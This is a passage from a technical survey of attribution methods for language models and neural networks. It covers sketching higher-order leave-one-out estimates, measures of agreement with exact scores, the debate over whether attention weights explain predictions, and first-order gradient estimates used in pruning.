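The estimates are reliable only if the higher-order coefficients shrink quickly. Let $T^{(r)}$ be the table of all coefficients of order $r$, and let $\lVert T^{(r)} \rVert_F$ be its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of its entries. The function $\phi$ is $\alpha$-stable if

$$\lVert T^{(r)} \rVert_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

for every positive number $B$ and every order $r \geq 1$. The function $\alpha$ may be infinite for some values of $B$, but the guarantee requires a finite $\alpha(4)$. The coefficients must then fall at least as fast as $1/4^r$, apart from a constant factor. If the calculation stops after order $N$, the neglected terms for one source add up to at most $\alpha(4)/(3 \times 4^N)$. With four orders, this is 1/768 of $\alpha(4)$.

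The 90% source in the attention example violates this requirement. Its coefficients shrink by only 10% at each order, so multiplying them by $4^r$ gives numbers that grow without limit. In that example, any source with more than a quarter of the attention also violates the requirement. A real model combines many attention steps, so the example doesn't show how fast a real model's coefficients fall, but it gives a reason to worry about prompts in which a single sentence dominates.

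In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) introduced stability for a different problem, predicting how a trained model would behave if its developers had left out some training examples. He motivates the condition by comparing it with continuity, which limits how much the output can change when the weights move in any single direction. Stability also limits the total effect over all directions, which is a much stronger condition when there are many sources.

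Suppose each of 10,000 sources has a second-order coefficient of 1 and no joint effects with the others. The largest effect in a single direction is 1, but the Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. The bound remains useful as the context grows only if $\alpha(4)$ does not grow with it, which in practice means that only a limited number of sources can have large effects. This seems plausible for a question answered by one passage, but less obviously so for a summary that draws on every page of a long document.

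Gunn tested the condition on microgpt, a very small language model trained on a list of names. The estimated norms fell faster than exponentially as he raised the order to 100. He then predicted what the model's loss on the name "max" would be without the 18 training names that contain an "x". Estimates using second- and third-order terms were more accurate than a linear one. The result is encouraging for that model, but it concerns deleting training data, and he did not examine how the norms change with more parameters or data.

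### Estimating the missing terms from random directions

The two-source table above shows how random directions can recover the LOO scores. We choose a direction $g$, with one number for each source, and calculate how the gradient changes as the weights move in that direction. For a quadratic function, half of this change is $Ag$. We then multiply each entry of $Ag$ by the matching entry of $g$.

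With $g = (1, 1)$, $Ag$ is $(-2, -1)$, and multiplying it by $g$ entry by entry leaves it unchanged. With $g = (1, -1)$, $Ag$ is $(-4, 3)$, which the multiplication changes to $(-4, -3)$. The average of the two results is $(-3, -2)$, the diagonal of $A$. The joint effect of the two sources cancels in the average because it raised both entries by 1 in the first case and lowered them by 1 in the second.

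Using two directions for two sources saves nothing, but with thousands of sources, a modest number of random directions gives an approximate answer for all of them at once. Computer scientists call this kind of compressed random summary a sketch.

Plus and minus signs are enough for second-order terms but not for higher ones. The square of a real number is never negative, so some unwanted terms would all have the same sign and could not cancel. Liaw and colleagues therefore follow Gunn in using complex numbers, whose powers can point in any direction and average to zero. For order $r$, their estimate for source $i$ from one direction is

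$$\mathrm{Re}\left[\frac{c_r(g)_i \; \bar{g}_i^{\,r-1}}{(r-1)!}\right],$$

where $c_r(g)$ is the order-$r$ part of the gradient calculation along $g$, $\bar{g}_i$ is the complex conjugate of $g_i$, and Re takes the real part. At second order, this is the calculation above with complex numbers in place of the signs.

To compute $c_r(g)$ for every order at once, the program replaces each number in the gradient calculation with a short polynomial in a variable $z$ and drops all powers above a chosen limit. The coefficients of the final polynomials give the required derivatives. The amount of computation grows only slightly faster than the number of orders, so the program never builds the tables with millions or billions of entries.

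Gunn's sketches apply this polynomial arithmetic to the output itself, which gives one number per order for each direction. Liaw and colleagues apply it to the gradient, which gives a separate number for every source and takes only a constant factor more computation. Their estimates are also less noisy. In the quadratic case, the noise in a source's estimate depends only on that source's row of $A$, whereas sketching only the output adds noise from the whole table to every estimate.

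Since each row contributes to only one estimate, only a few sources can have very noisy estimates. If the squared noise levels of all the sources add up to at most 1, then at most $K$ sources can have a squared noise level above $1/K$. The researcher can remove those sources one at a time and measure their scores exactly. For each remaining source, one sketch has a noise level of at most $1/\sqrt{K}$, and averaging $m$ sketches reduces it to $1/\sqrt{mK}$. Setting both $m$ and $K$ to $1/\varepsilon$ gives an error of about $\varepsilon$ from $2/\varepsilon$ calculations, while averaging alone would take about $1/\varepsilon^2$. For an error of 0.01, the combined method takes 200 calculations and averaging alone takes about 10,000.

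The complete algorithm has four steps:

1. Calculate the sketches in $m$ random directions.
2. For each source and each order, discard the most extreme results and average the rest. Use the same sketches to estimate how noisy each source's result is.
3. Remove the $K$ sources with the noisiest estimates, one at a time, and record the exact output.
4. For all other sources, add the value at the full prompt, the gradient and the estimated higher-order terms.

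Discarding extreme results matters because the estimate multiplies random numbers together, which occasionally produces a value so huge that it alone can distort an ordinary average.

### The guarantee and its limits

Liaw and colleagues prove that, with a fixed high probability such as 99%, the algorithm estimates every $\phi(e_i)$ to within $\varepsilon\,\alpha(4)$ using

$$O\left(\min\left\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}\right)$$

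evaluation calls. The $O$ means that the count grows no faster than this expression, apart from a constant factor. The minimum appears because the algorithm simply removes every source when that takes fewer calls. Once $n$ is large, the number of calls no longer depends on it, so a context of a million tokens needs no more calls than one of 100,000, provided that $\alpha(4)$ is the same.

A direct adaptation of Gunn's method needs about $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ calls, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. For 100,000 tokens and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this comes to about 115,000, compared with about 215 for sketching the gradient. Both figures leave out constant factors, so they show the advantage of sketching but not how many calls a user would make.

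Gunn's approach has an advantage for finding duplicated facts, which single removals miss. His bound for training data covers deleting any small set, and the number of sketches needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets. The adaptation to contexts should therefore be able to estimate all 4,950 pairs among 100 sentences with about twice as many sketches as single sentences need, although the error bound for pairs uses the larger quantity $\alpha(4\sqrt{2})$.

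One call returns the output, its gradient and as many higher derivatives of the gradient along one direction as the user requests. The initial output and gradient at the full prompt are not counted. An ordinary forward pass with one source missing also counts as one call, although it takes much less computation than a sketch. Sketches need more memory too, and key-value caching helps them little because each random direction changes the weights of all the sources at once.

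The constants in the proof are large. For $\varepsilon = 1/16$ and a 99% chance of success, the proof's settings give $m \approx 19{,}100$ sketches and $K \approx 360$ exact removals. The algorithm would therefore make fewer calls than direct removal only when the context has more than 19,500 units. Such proofs often use larger constants than an algorithm needs in practice, so fewer sketches may work well, but the guarantee would not cover them.

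The error also depends on $\alpha(4)$, which the user does not know in advance. If $\alpha(4)$ were 10 for the museum example, choosing $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would allow an error of 0.1 in the log-probability. That is small compared with the first sentence's score of 3.50, but it could easily change the sign of the architect sentence's score of 0.02.

Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better if it learns about the model only through such calls. Their proof uses the quadratic functions again. Each call reveals at most the products of $A$ with two chosen vectors, and the algorithm has to work out the diagonal. If the entries of $A$ are random and there are too few calls, at least half of the diagonal entries remain uncertain. Guessing each of them well isn't enough, because the guarantee covers the largest error, and the largest of many random errors is bigger than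 a typical one by a factor that grows like the square root of a logarithm. The required number of calls is therefore at least of order

$$\min\left\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\},$$

the same as the upper bound apart from the constant.

This lower bound applies to the hardest stable functions, and a prompt in which few sources matter may be easier. The bound also doesn't cover methods that use more than the results of calls. Key-value caching, a modest example, uses the model's structure to reduce the work within each pass, but not the number of passes.

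### A test on twelve passages

The paper tests the algorithm on only one model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (about one billion parameters), and one prompt. The prompt contains twelve short, invented news items and asks what colour a ceramic coating turns when heated. The seventh item gives the answer, blue, and the others are about unrelated subjects. Liaw and colleagues fixed the model's response, used its summed log-probability as the output measure, and gave each item one deletion weight.

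They first ranked the items by the size of their gradients. The seventh item had the largest, so they measured the exact effect of removing it and kept it in the prompt while sketching the other eleven. They ran 128 trials of 8 sketches each. For each item and order, they dropped the highest and lowest of the eight results and averaged the other six.

Removing the seventh item lowered the log-probability most. With that item always present, the estimated norms of the coefficients decreased over the four orders examined, which is consistent with stability. In the results shown for four of the other items, sketches of the gradient varied less between trials than the same number of sketches of the output alone. The noise estimate stayed above the observed variation, which is necessary if the algorithm is to use that estimate to select sources for exact removal.

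The prompt favoured the method, because a single item contained the answer and the eleven that remained after the researchers set it aside were irrelevant to the question. The gradient also identified the dominant item correctly here, but the attention example and the quadratic function show that it can fail to. The algorithm in the proof avoids this risk by choosing sources by their estimated noise. Four decreasing norms are also limited evidence for a condition that covers every order, especially since the stability assumption in this test applies only to the prompt with the answer kept in place.

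Liaw and colleagues call the experiments "extremely minimal, and intended as a proof of concept", and add that removing all twelve items directly may be faster. Each trial used nine calls, eight for sketches and one for an exact removal, while the direct method needs twelve ordinary passes. Every sketch required a gradient, derivatives up to fourth order and 64-bit complex arithmetic, so the nine calls probably took more computation than the twelve passes. The method should save computation when the number of sources in a context is much larger than the number of calls the sketches need, but Liaw and colleagues did not test it on contexts that large.

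## How agreement is scored, and the experiments on attention weights

Most attribution methods that are faster than leave-one-out (LOO) have no proven limit on their error, and many produce scores on a different scale. Attention weights, for example, are shares that add up to 1. Researchers therefore calculate exact LOO scores for a set of test inputs and check how well the method's scores agree with them. Several measures express this agreement as one number, and the choice of measure can change which of two methods scores better.

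### Measures of agreement

Kendall's tau compares features two at a time. A pair is concordant if both scorings put the same feature ahead, and discordant if they do not. With $n$ features, $C$ concordant pairs, $D$ discordant pairs and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Tau is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders, and about 0 for unrelated orders. The share of concordant pairs is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.3 means that 65% of pairs are in the same order.

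Spearman's rho uses $d_i$, the difference between feature $i$'s positions in the two rankings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Because of the squares, one feature that is far out of place lowers rho more than several features that are each out by one.

Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves. If $x_i$ is the exact score of feature $i$, $y_i$ is the method's score, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages, then

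$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

Pearson correlation equals 1 whenever the method's scores are an increasing linear function of the exact scores, even if the two are on different scales. A single very large score can largely determine the result.

Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ features with the highest exact scores that also rank in the method's top $k$. The researcher has to choose $k$.

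Average precision scores a method's ranking against a list of the features that matter. The researcher goes down the ranking and, at each feature that is on the list, records what share of the features so far are on the list. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If two features matter and the method ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these scores over all test examples.

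Liu and colleagues decide which sources matter using a statistical test for outliers, the generalized extreme Studentized deviate test. They take the highest LOO score, subtract the mean of all the scores, and divide by the standard deviation. If the result exceeds a critical value that depends on the number of sources, they count the source as an outlier, set it aside, and repeat the calculation on the rest. They stop at the first source that falls short, or after 50 sources.

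This procedure detects only high scores, so it never lists a sentence that made the response much less likely. In a very short context, it can also miss two important sources, because each one's score raises the mean and standard deviation used to test the other. If two of six sources score 5 and the others score almost nothing, each 5 is only 1.29 standard deviations above the mean. The critical value is 1.89, so the procedure stops at once and finds no outliers. With 41 sources, the same two scores would stand out clearly.

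### How the choice of measure can reverse a verdict

Suppose six features, A to F, have exact scores of 5, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. One method ranks them A F E D C B, and another ranks them B C D E F A. Calculating Pearson's correlation also requires each method's scores. Suppose the first method gives A to F scores of 5, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06, and the second gives A a score of 0.01 and the other features their exact scores.

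| Measure | A F E D C B | B C D E F A |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Spearman's rho | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| Pearson's correlation | 1.00 | −0.65 |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 0 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Average precision for finding A | 1 | 0.17 |

Of the 15 pairs, five include A. The A-first ranking gets those five right and the other ten wrong, so its tau is $(5-10)/15$. The A-last ranking does the reverse, so its tau is $(10-5)/15$. But the ten pairs without A hardly matter. If the scores are drops in log-probability, removing A makes the response about 150 times less likely, while removing B makes it about 6% less likely. Anyone looking for the sentence an answer depends on would want the A-first method, even though it has the lower tau and rho.

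The A-first method scores higher on top-$k$ overlap at $k=1$, the A-last method scores higher at $k=3$, and the two tie at $k=2$. Average precision avoids this dependence on $k$ by taking the number of important features from the data, but its value depends on the total number of features. A random ranking has an expected average precision of 0.41 for finding A among six features, and 0.10 for finding one important sentence among 41. A mean average precision (mAP) of 0.4 is therefore no better than guessing on very short contexts, but well above it on longer ones.

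### Tests that need no exact scores

All these measures require exact LOO scores. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses two tests that don't, because they check a method's scores against fewer removals.

The top-$k$ log-probability drop is the effect of removing the $k$ sources that a method ranks highest. If $S_k$ is the set of those sources,

$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus S_k).$$

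A larger drop means the method found sources that matter more to the response. Each value of $k$ requires only one forward pass in addition to the one on the full context. In the six-feature example, the top-1 drop is 5 for the A-first method and 0.06 for the A-last method.

When $k=1$, the drop is the LOO score of the source that the method ranks first. No method can therefore beat LOO, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues call it an oracle for $k=1$. With larger $k$, another method can produce a larger drop than LOO. Suppose two sentences both state the answer, and removing both lowers the log-probability by 5, but removing either alone changes nothing. A third sentence has a LOO score of 0.3. LOO ranks the third sentence first, so its top two include only one of the duplicates, and removing them may lower the log-probability by as little as 0.3. A method that ranks the two duplicates first gets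 a drop of about 5, even though its ranking disagrees with LOO's.

Removing almost any text changes the probability of a response somewhat, so the drop needs to be compared with the drop from random removal. In one comparison in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, removing three segments at random lowered the average log-likelihood of the response by 0.107. The drop was 0.802 for segments chosen by ContextCite, 0.879 for SHAP and 0.917 for the paper's own method. Because these figures are averages, they are not comparable with drops in a summed log-probability.

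Cohen-Wang and colleagues' other test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), measures how well a method's scores predict the effects of many different removals. Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced it in *TRAK* (2023) to evaluate methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data. For a context, the researcher draws $m$ random subsets of the sources, $V_1, \dots, V_m$, and records the actual probability of the response with only those sources present. The prediction for each subset is the sum of its sources' scores, $s_i$. The LDS is Spearman's rho between the two lists:

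$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\left(\left\{p(R \mid Q, V_j)\right\}_{j=1}^m,\ \Big\{\sum_{i \in V_j} s_i\Big\}_{j=1}^m\right).$$

Since rho depends only on order, log-probabilities would give the same result as probabilities.

If the effects in the six-feature example are additive, the LDS over all 64 subsets is roughly 0.9 for the A-first method and 0.6 for the A-last method, so LDS and average precision both rank the A-first method higher. But 0.6 is fairly high for a method that puts the only important feature last. The A-last method reaches it because it correctly orders the 32 subsets with A among themselves, and likewise the 32 without A, even though the differences within each group are tiny.

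The LDS also measures something broader than agreement with LOO. If each of 41 sentences has an even chance of staying, a typical subset lacks about 20 of them, while LOO removes only one at a time. In the earlier case of two features, either of which suffices to produce the output, both LOO scores are 0, so the prediction is 0 for every subset and rho is undefined. Shapley values of 2.5 each give an LDS of 0.82 over the four subsets. A method can therefore have a higher LDS than exact LOO. Such a method is useful for predicting joint removals, but its LDS is little evidence of how well it approximates LOO.

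### Jain and Wallace's comparison

In 2019, Jain and Wallace used Kendall's tau to compare attention weights with gradients and LOO scores. Their models were small classifiers and question-answering systems, and their figures are now mainly of historical interest. The study still helps show what a low correlation with LOO can and cannot establish.

Their main model encodes a text with a BiLSTM, which reads the words in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. An attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and the model predicts from the weighted average of the hidden states. Researchers often displayed these weights as a heat map over the words to explain the prediction. This assumes that the weight on a word's hidden state reflects that word's importance, although the hidden state may contain information from the whole text.

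For comparison, Jain and Wallace also trained models with a much simpler "averaging" encoder, which calculates each vector from one word alone. The tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news and newsgroup posts by topic, recognizing diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries, answering questions about CNN articles, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each test text, they

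1. ran the model and recorded the attention weights and the prediction;
2. calculated the size of the gradient for each word, holding the attention weights fixed;
3. removed each word in turn, ran the model again and recorded how far the prediction moved, ignoring the direction;
4. calculated tau between the attention weights and the gradients, and between the attention weights and the LOO scores.

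The table gives the mean tau for a selection of the tasks. Where there are several figures, each is for one class.

| Task | Average length in tokens | Attention and LOO, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment of sentences) | 19 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDB (sentiment of reviews) | 179 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 |
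| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 36 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Anemia (acute or chronic) | 2,188 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| CNN (question answering) | 761 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| SNLI (inference) | 14 | 0.44, 0.43, 0.44 | 0.36, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.54, 0.59, 0.53 |

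A tau of 0.34 means attention and LOO put about 67% of word pairs in the same order. The lower tau of 0.05 for 20 Newsgroups corresponds to about 53%, barely better than chance. Its standard deviation was 0.15, so the correlation was probably negative for many posts.

Statistical significance is a poor measure of agreement because it depends heavily on text length. On IMDB, the correlation was significant for about 98% of reviews, compared with 47% of SST sentences, although the mean tau was slightly lower on IMDB. A long text has so many words that even a weak correlation is unlikely to be due to chance.

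Gradients agreed with LOO much better than attention did, with tau more than 0.2 higher on average, except on SNLI. The encoder made an even larger difference, as tau between attention and LOO was about 0.375 higher on average with the averaging encoder than with the BiLSTM.

Some algebra shows why the averaging encoder behaves so differently. Let $h_t$ be the vector for word $t$, $\alpha_t$ its attention weight, $h_\alpha$ the weighted average of all the vectors, and $z = \theta \cdot h_\alpha$ the number from which the classifier calculates its probability. Removing word $t$ leaves the other vectors as they were and scales up their weights so that they again add up to 1. The change is

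$$z - z_{-t} = \frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\;\theta \cdot (h_t - h_\alpha).$$

A higher attention weight therefore goes with a larger change in the output when the word is removed, unless the word's vector has nearly the same effect on the output as the average. In a BiLSTM, the formula no longer holds because removing a word can change the hidden states and attention weights of all the other words. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing of information between words caused the poor agreement.

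### Do irrelevant words explain the low correlations?

Most words in a review have little effect on the prediction, so their importance ranking may be largely arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that such words could add noise to tau and lower it artificially.

The effect could be large. An average IMDB review has 179 words and therefore 15,931 pairs. If only ten words matter, 14,196 of those pairs (89%) contain only unimportant words. A method that ordered every pair involving an important word correctly and the rest at random would have an expected tau of only 0.11. The observed 0.30 is therefore compatible with attention finding all the important words and, as the A-last ranking shows, equally compatible with attention missing them.

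Jain and Wallace reply that noise should lower the correlation between gradients and LOO just as much, and should also lower the correlation for the averaging encoder, yet both were considerably higher. This shows that tau need not be low on such texts. It is weaker evidence that attention misses the important words, because small LOO scores aren't necessarily noise. If removing "of" changes the prediction by 0.002 and removing "the" changes it by 0.001, the gradients may well reflect the same difference, since both measures describe how the output responds to the input. Gradients could then agree with LOO on all the words while attention agreed only on the important ones.

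They concede this possibility, and say it would be hard to choose $k$ and then compare top-$k$ sets that contain different words. One way to avoid this difficulty is to run an outlier test and then compute average precision, though this requires choosing a significance level.

Jain and Wallace do not treat LOO or gradients as "ground truth", and they say it is subjective how strong the correlation should be before attention counts as a reliable explanation. The low correlations show that the full ranking by attention often differs from the full ranking by LOO in these models, but not which ranking is wrong.

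### Later comparisons with leave-one-out

Abnar and Zuidema (2020) compared attention with a version of LOO called blank-out in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for unknown words and measured the change in the probability of the correct class. Replacing a word this way may not have the same effect as deleting it. Their main model was a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. For example, the verb after "the key to the cabinets" should be singular to agree with "key".

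In the last layer, Spearman's rho between raw attention weights and blank-out scores averaged only 0.29 over 2,000 test sentences. By then, each position holds a mixture of information from many words, so attention to a position is not attention to the word that was originally there. Abnar and Zuidema therefore traced the weights back through all the layers. Their method, attention rollout, first allows for the fact that each layer adds its result to what was already at that position. If $W$ is the table of attention weights in a layer, averaged over its eight parallel attention heads, they use

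$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for each position keeping its own content. They then multiply the tables for successive layers.

For example, suppose in the first layer word Y's position attends only to word X, while X and the position used for classification attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the classification position attends only to Y's position. Raw attention in the second layer gives Y all the weight and X none. But after the first layer, Y's position contains X and Y in equal parts. Rollout gives X and Y a weight of 0.25 each, and the remaining 0.5 goes to the classification position.

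A related method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow from each word to the output. In the last layer, the correlation with blank-out was 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, so on this task following the weights through all six layers was little better than reading them before much mixing had taken place.

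It is also uncertain how far these results extend. Abnar and Zuidema tried the methods on a larger pretrained model, DistilBERT, for the sentiment of film-review sentences, but they report only correlations with gradients for that model. In the last layer, these were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) points out that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention and used no benchmark that was independent of the model. The lack of such a benchmark limits what we can conclude from the correlations about explanation in general, but it doesn't count against rollout as a low-compute substitute for blank-out scores, which are supposed to depend on the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both use summed raw attention weights as a baseline for large language models.

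In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) examined sparse attention as a proposed remedy. Ordinary attention gives every position some weight, while sparse attention sets many weights to exactly zero, which some researchers expected to make the important words easier to identify. Meister and colleagues varied the degree of sparsity in BiLSTM and transformer classifiers and found that, on IMDB, attention's correlation with both gradients and LOO fell as attention became sparser.

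They used a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties, called tau-b. If $N$ is the total number of pairs, and $T_x$ and $T_y$ are the numbers of pairs tied in each scoring,

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_x)(N-T_y)}}.$$

Part of the decline may come from how tau-b handles ties. Suppose sparse attention picks out exactly the ten most important of 179 words, in the correct order, and gives the other 169 a weight of zero. The 14,196 pairs among those 169 words are then tied in the attention weights but usually not in the LOO scores. Only the other 1,735 pairs are concordant, so tau-b is $\sqrt{1{,}735/15{,}931} \approx 0.33$, even though the selection is perfect. A falling tau-b therefore doesn't by itself show that sparse attention is worse at finding important words.

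Meister and colleagues also found that, across all the models, attention correlated notably better with the gradient-based importance of the hidden states than with that of the words at the same positions. This result doesn't depend on ties in the same way, and it supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that mixing in the encoder separates attention from the input. Meister and colleagues agree that importance measures are not ground truth, and that a low correlation does not rule out attention as an explanation.

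### Tests of other claims about attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also used removal, but inside the model. They set the attention weight on one or more hidden states to zero, scaled up the remaining weights, and reran only the final classification layer. The other hidden states still contained any information they had taken from the words at the zeroed positions. The test therefore measures how much the last step depends on a hidden state, which can differ greatly from the corresponding word's LOO score.

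Removing the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a randomly chosen one. But in a set of models that attend to sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class for at least 84% of the test documents. Serrano and Smith then removed hidden states in ranked order, highest first, until the predicted class changed. In each of 16 models with an encoder that mixes information between words, ranking by gradients needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients, or better. These results point to the same role for the encoder as Jain and Wallace's do, but they are not evidence about agreement with LOO scores for words.

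The best-known reply to Jain and Wallace, *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), also does not dispute the LOO comparison. Wiegreffe and Pinter call the correlation experiments "convincing" and dispute the argument from replacing attention weights. Jain and Wallace had shown that they could often replace a model's attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction, and they took this as evidence that the original weights do not explain the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the replacement weights did not come from any trained model, and that an explanation need not be the only possible one.

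One of their checks does help interpret the LOO figures. They trained the BiLSTM models with equal attention on every position instead of learned attention. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, so learned attention hardly mattered for those tasks. That may be one reason attention and LOO agreed so poorly on 20 Newsgroups. It can't be the whole explanation, because attention and LOO agreed about as well on AG News as on SST.

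Another check tests whether attention weights carry useful information about words. Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed the weights from a trained BiLSTM on a simpler network that processes each word separately. For diabetes, the simpler network reached an F1 score of 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal weights. It scored 0.503 with weights from a model they had trained to make similar predictions with different attention. The BiLSTM's attention had evidently picked out words that help to diagnose diabetes. But a word can help another model without affecting the original one much, for instance when a discharge summary mentions the disease several times, so this result is compatible with a low correlation between attention and LOO.

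*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side of the wider dispute, which remains unsettled. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that earlier formal arguments against attention are incorrect, and that a component they call efficient attention has a causal role in predictions. Their claim concerns which parts of the attention weights affect the output, and it could be true even if ranking words by raw attention gave a very different order from ranking them by LOO.

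## Gradient estimates tested against the deletion of a network's parts

In Jain and Wallace's experiments, gradients agreed with leave-one-out (LOO) scores better than attention weights did. One likely reason is that a gradient can be used to estimate the LOO score directly, by multiplying the derivative for each feature by the change that removal would make to that feature. The same calculation works for a part of the network, such as a neuron. Researchers trying to shrink networks or understand how they work have compared these estimates with the effects of actually deleting thousands of parts.

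### The first-order estimate

Suppose removing feature $i$ means changing its value from $x_i$ to a baseline $b_i$, often zero. Then

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i \approx (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

After a single backward pass, each estimate takes only one multiplication. If a feature consists of several numbers, as a word's vector does, the estimate is the sum of the products.

The estimate is exact for a linear model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. With \$100,000 in the first investment and \$1,000 in the second, removing each lowers the predicted capital by \$105,000 and \$10,000 respectively. The derivatives alone, 1.05 and 10, rank the second investment higher. An investor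 would use the derivatives to decide where to put the next dollar, and the products of derivative and amount invested to see how much each investment contributes to the predicted capital.

The estimate fails when the output has levelled off, which is called saturation. Take $f(x) = \sigma(10x - 5)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. At $x = 1$, deleting the feature lowers the output from 0.9933 to 0.0067, a change of 0.987. But the curve is almost flat there, so the derivative and the estimate are both only 0.066. At $x = 0.5$, where the curve is steepest, the estimate is too large, at 1.25 compared with a true change of 0.49.

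Ancona and colleagues show that with a zero baseline, the LOO score is exactly $x_i$ times the average derivative as feature $i$ moves from zero to its present value and the other features stay fixed. The first-order estimate replaces that average with the derivative at the present value. Its error therefore comes from curvature in the output along that path, and interactions between features don't cause it by themselves. For example, $f = 5x_1x_2$ requires both features, and at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ both derivatives are 5, the same as the LOO scores. For $f = 5(x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2)$, where either feature is enough, the derivatives and LOO scores at the same point are all 0, so the gradient estimate misses redundant features just as LOO does.

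Integrated Gradients moves all the features together and gives each one 2.5 in both cases, the same as its Shapley value. It takes more computation than a single gradient, and its estimates here are further from LOO, although it would correct the error in the sigmoid example.

Ancona and colleagues prove that when a model is linear, LOO and the four gradient-based methods they study give the same scores. The sum of the removed features' scores equals the change in the output for every possible set of features only when the model is linear. To see how far real networks depart from this equality, they removed 100 random sets of $n$ features from each input and calculated Pearson's correlation between the actual changes in the output and the sums of the scores. They averaged the result over a thousand inputs per dataset. At $n = 1$, this is the correlation between a method's scores and the LOO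 scores.

On film reviews with a very shallow network, all the methods were equivalent because each word contributed almost independently of the others. On handwritten digits, the derivative times the input was sometimes closer to leave-one-out than the more elaborate gradient methods. But on Inception V3, a much larger network that classifies photographs, none of the gradient-based methods predicted the sign of a single pixel's effect well, so a small feature size is not enough to guarantee a good estimate.

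### Deleting units to shrink a network

Researchers were already using the first-order estimate in the late 1980s for pruning, which means deleting parts of a trained network to make it smaller or faster. Pruning studies usually measure how a deletion changes the network's error over a whole dataset, so the score describes a unit's overall effect, not its effect on one prediction.

In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, proposed a measure of relevance for finding the units most critical to performance, both to understand a network and to trim it. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, explain that a unit's relevance is the error without the unit minus the error with it. Instead of running the network without each unit, Mozer and Smolensky multiplied the output $o_j$ of each unit $j$ by a gate $\alpha_j$, so that a unit $i$ in the next layer computes

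$$o_i = f\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,\alpha_j\,o_j\Big).$$

Setting the gate $\alpha_j$ to 1 leaves unit $j$ unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the unit. The relevance is approximately $-\partial E/\partial\alpha_j$ at $\alpha_j = 1$, where $E$ is the error. By the chain rule, this derivative is the unit's output times the derivative of the error with respect to its gated output, so it gives the same first-order estimate as before.

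The accuracy of the gradient estimate also depends on the error function. Suppose the correct output is 1, the network gives 0.99, and all of that comes from one unit. Removing the unit raises the squared error from 0.0001 to almost 1, but the gradient estimate of this increase is only about 0.02, because the squared error is nearly flat close to the correct output. With the absolute error, the true increase and the estimate are both 0.99. A software manual's page on the method, *Skeletonization* (1995), specifies a linear error function for this calculation.

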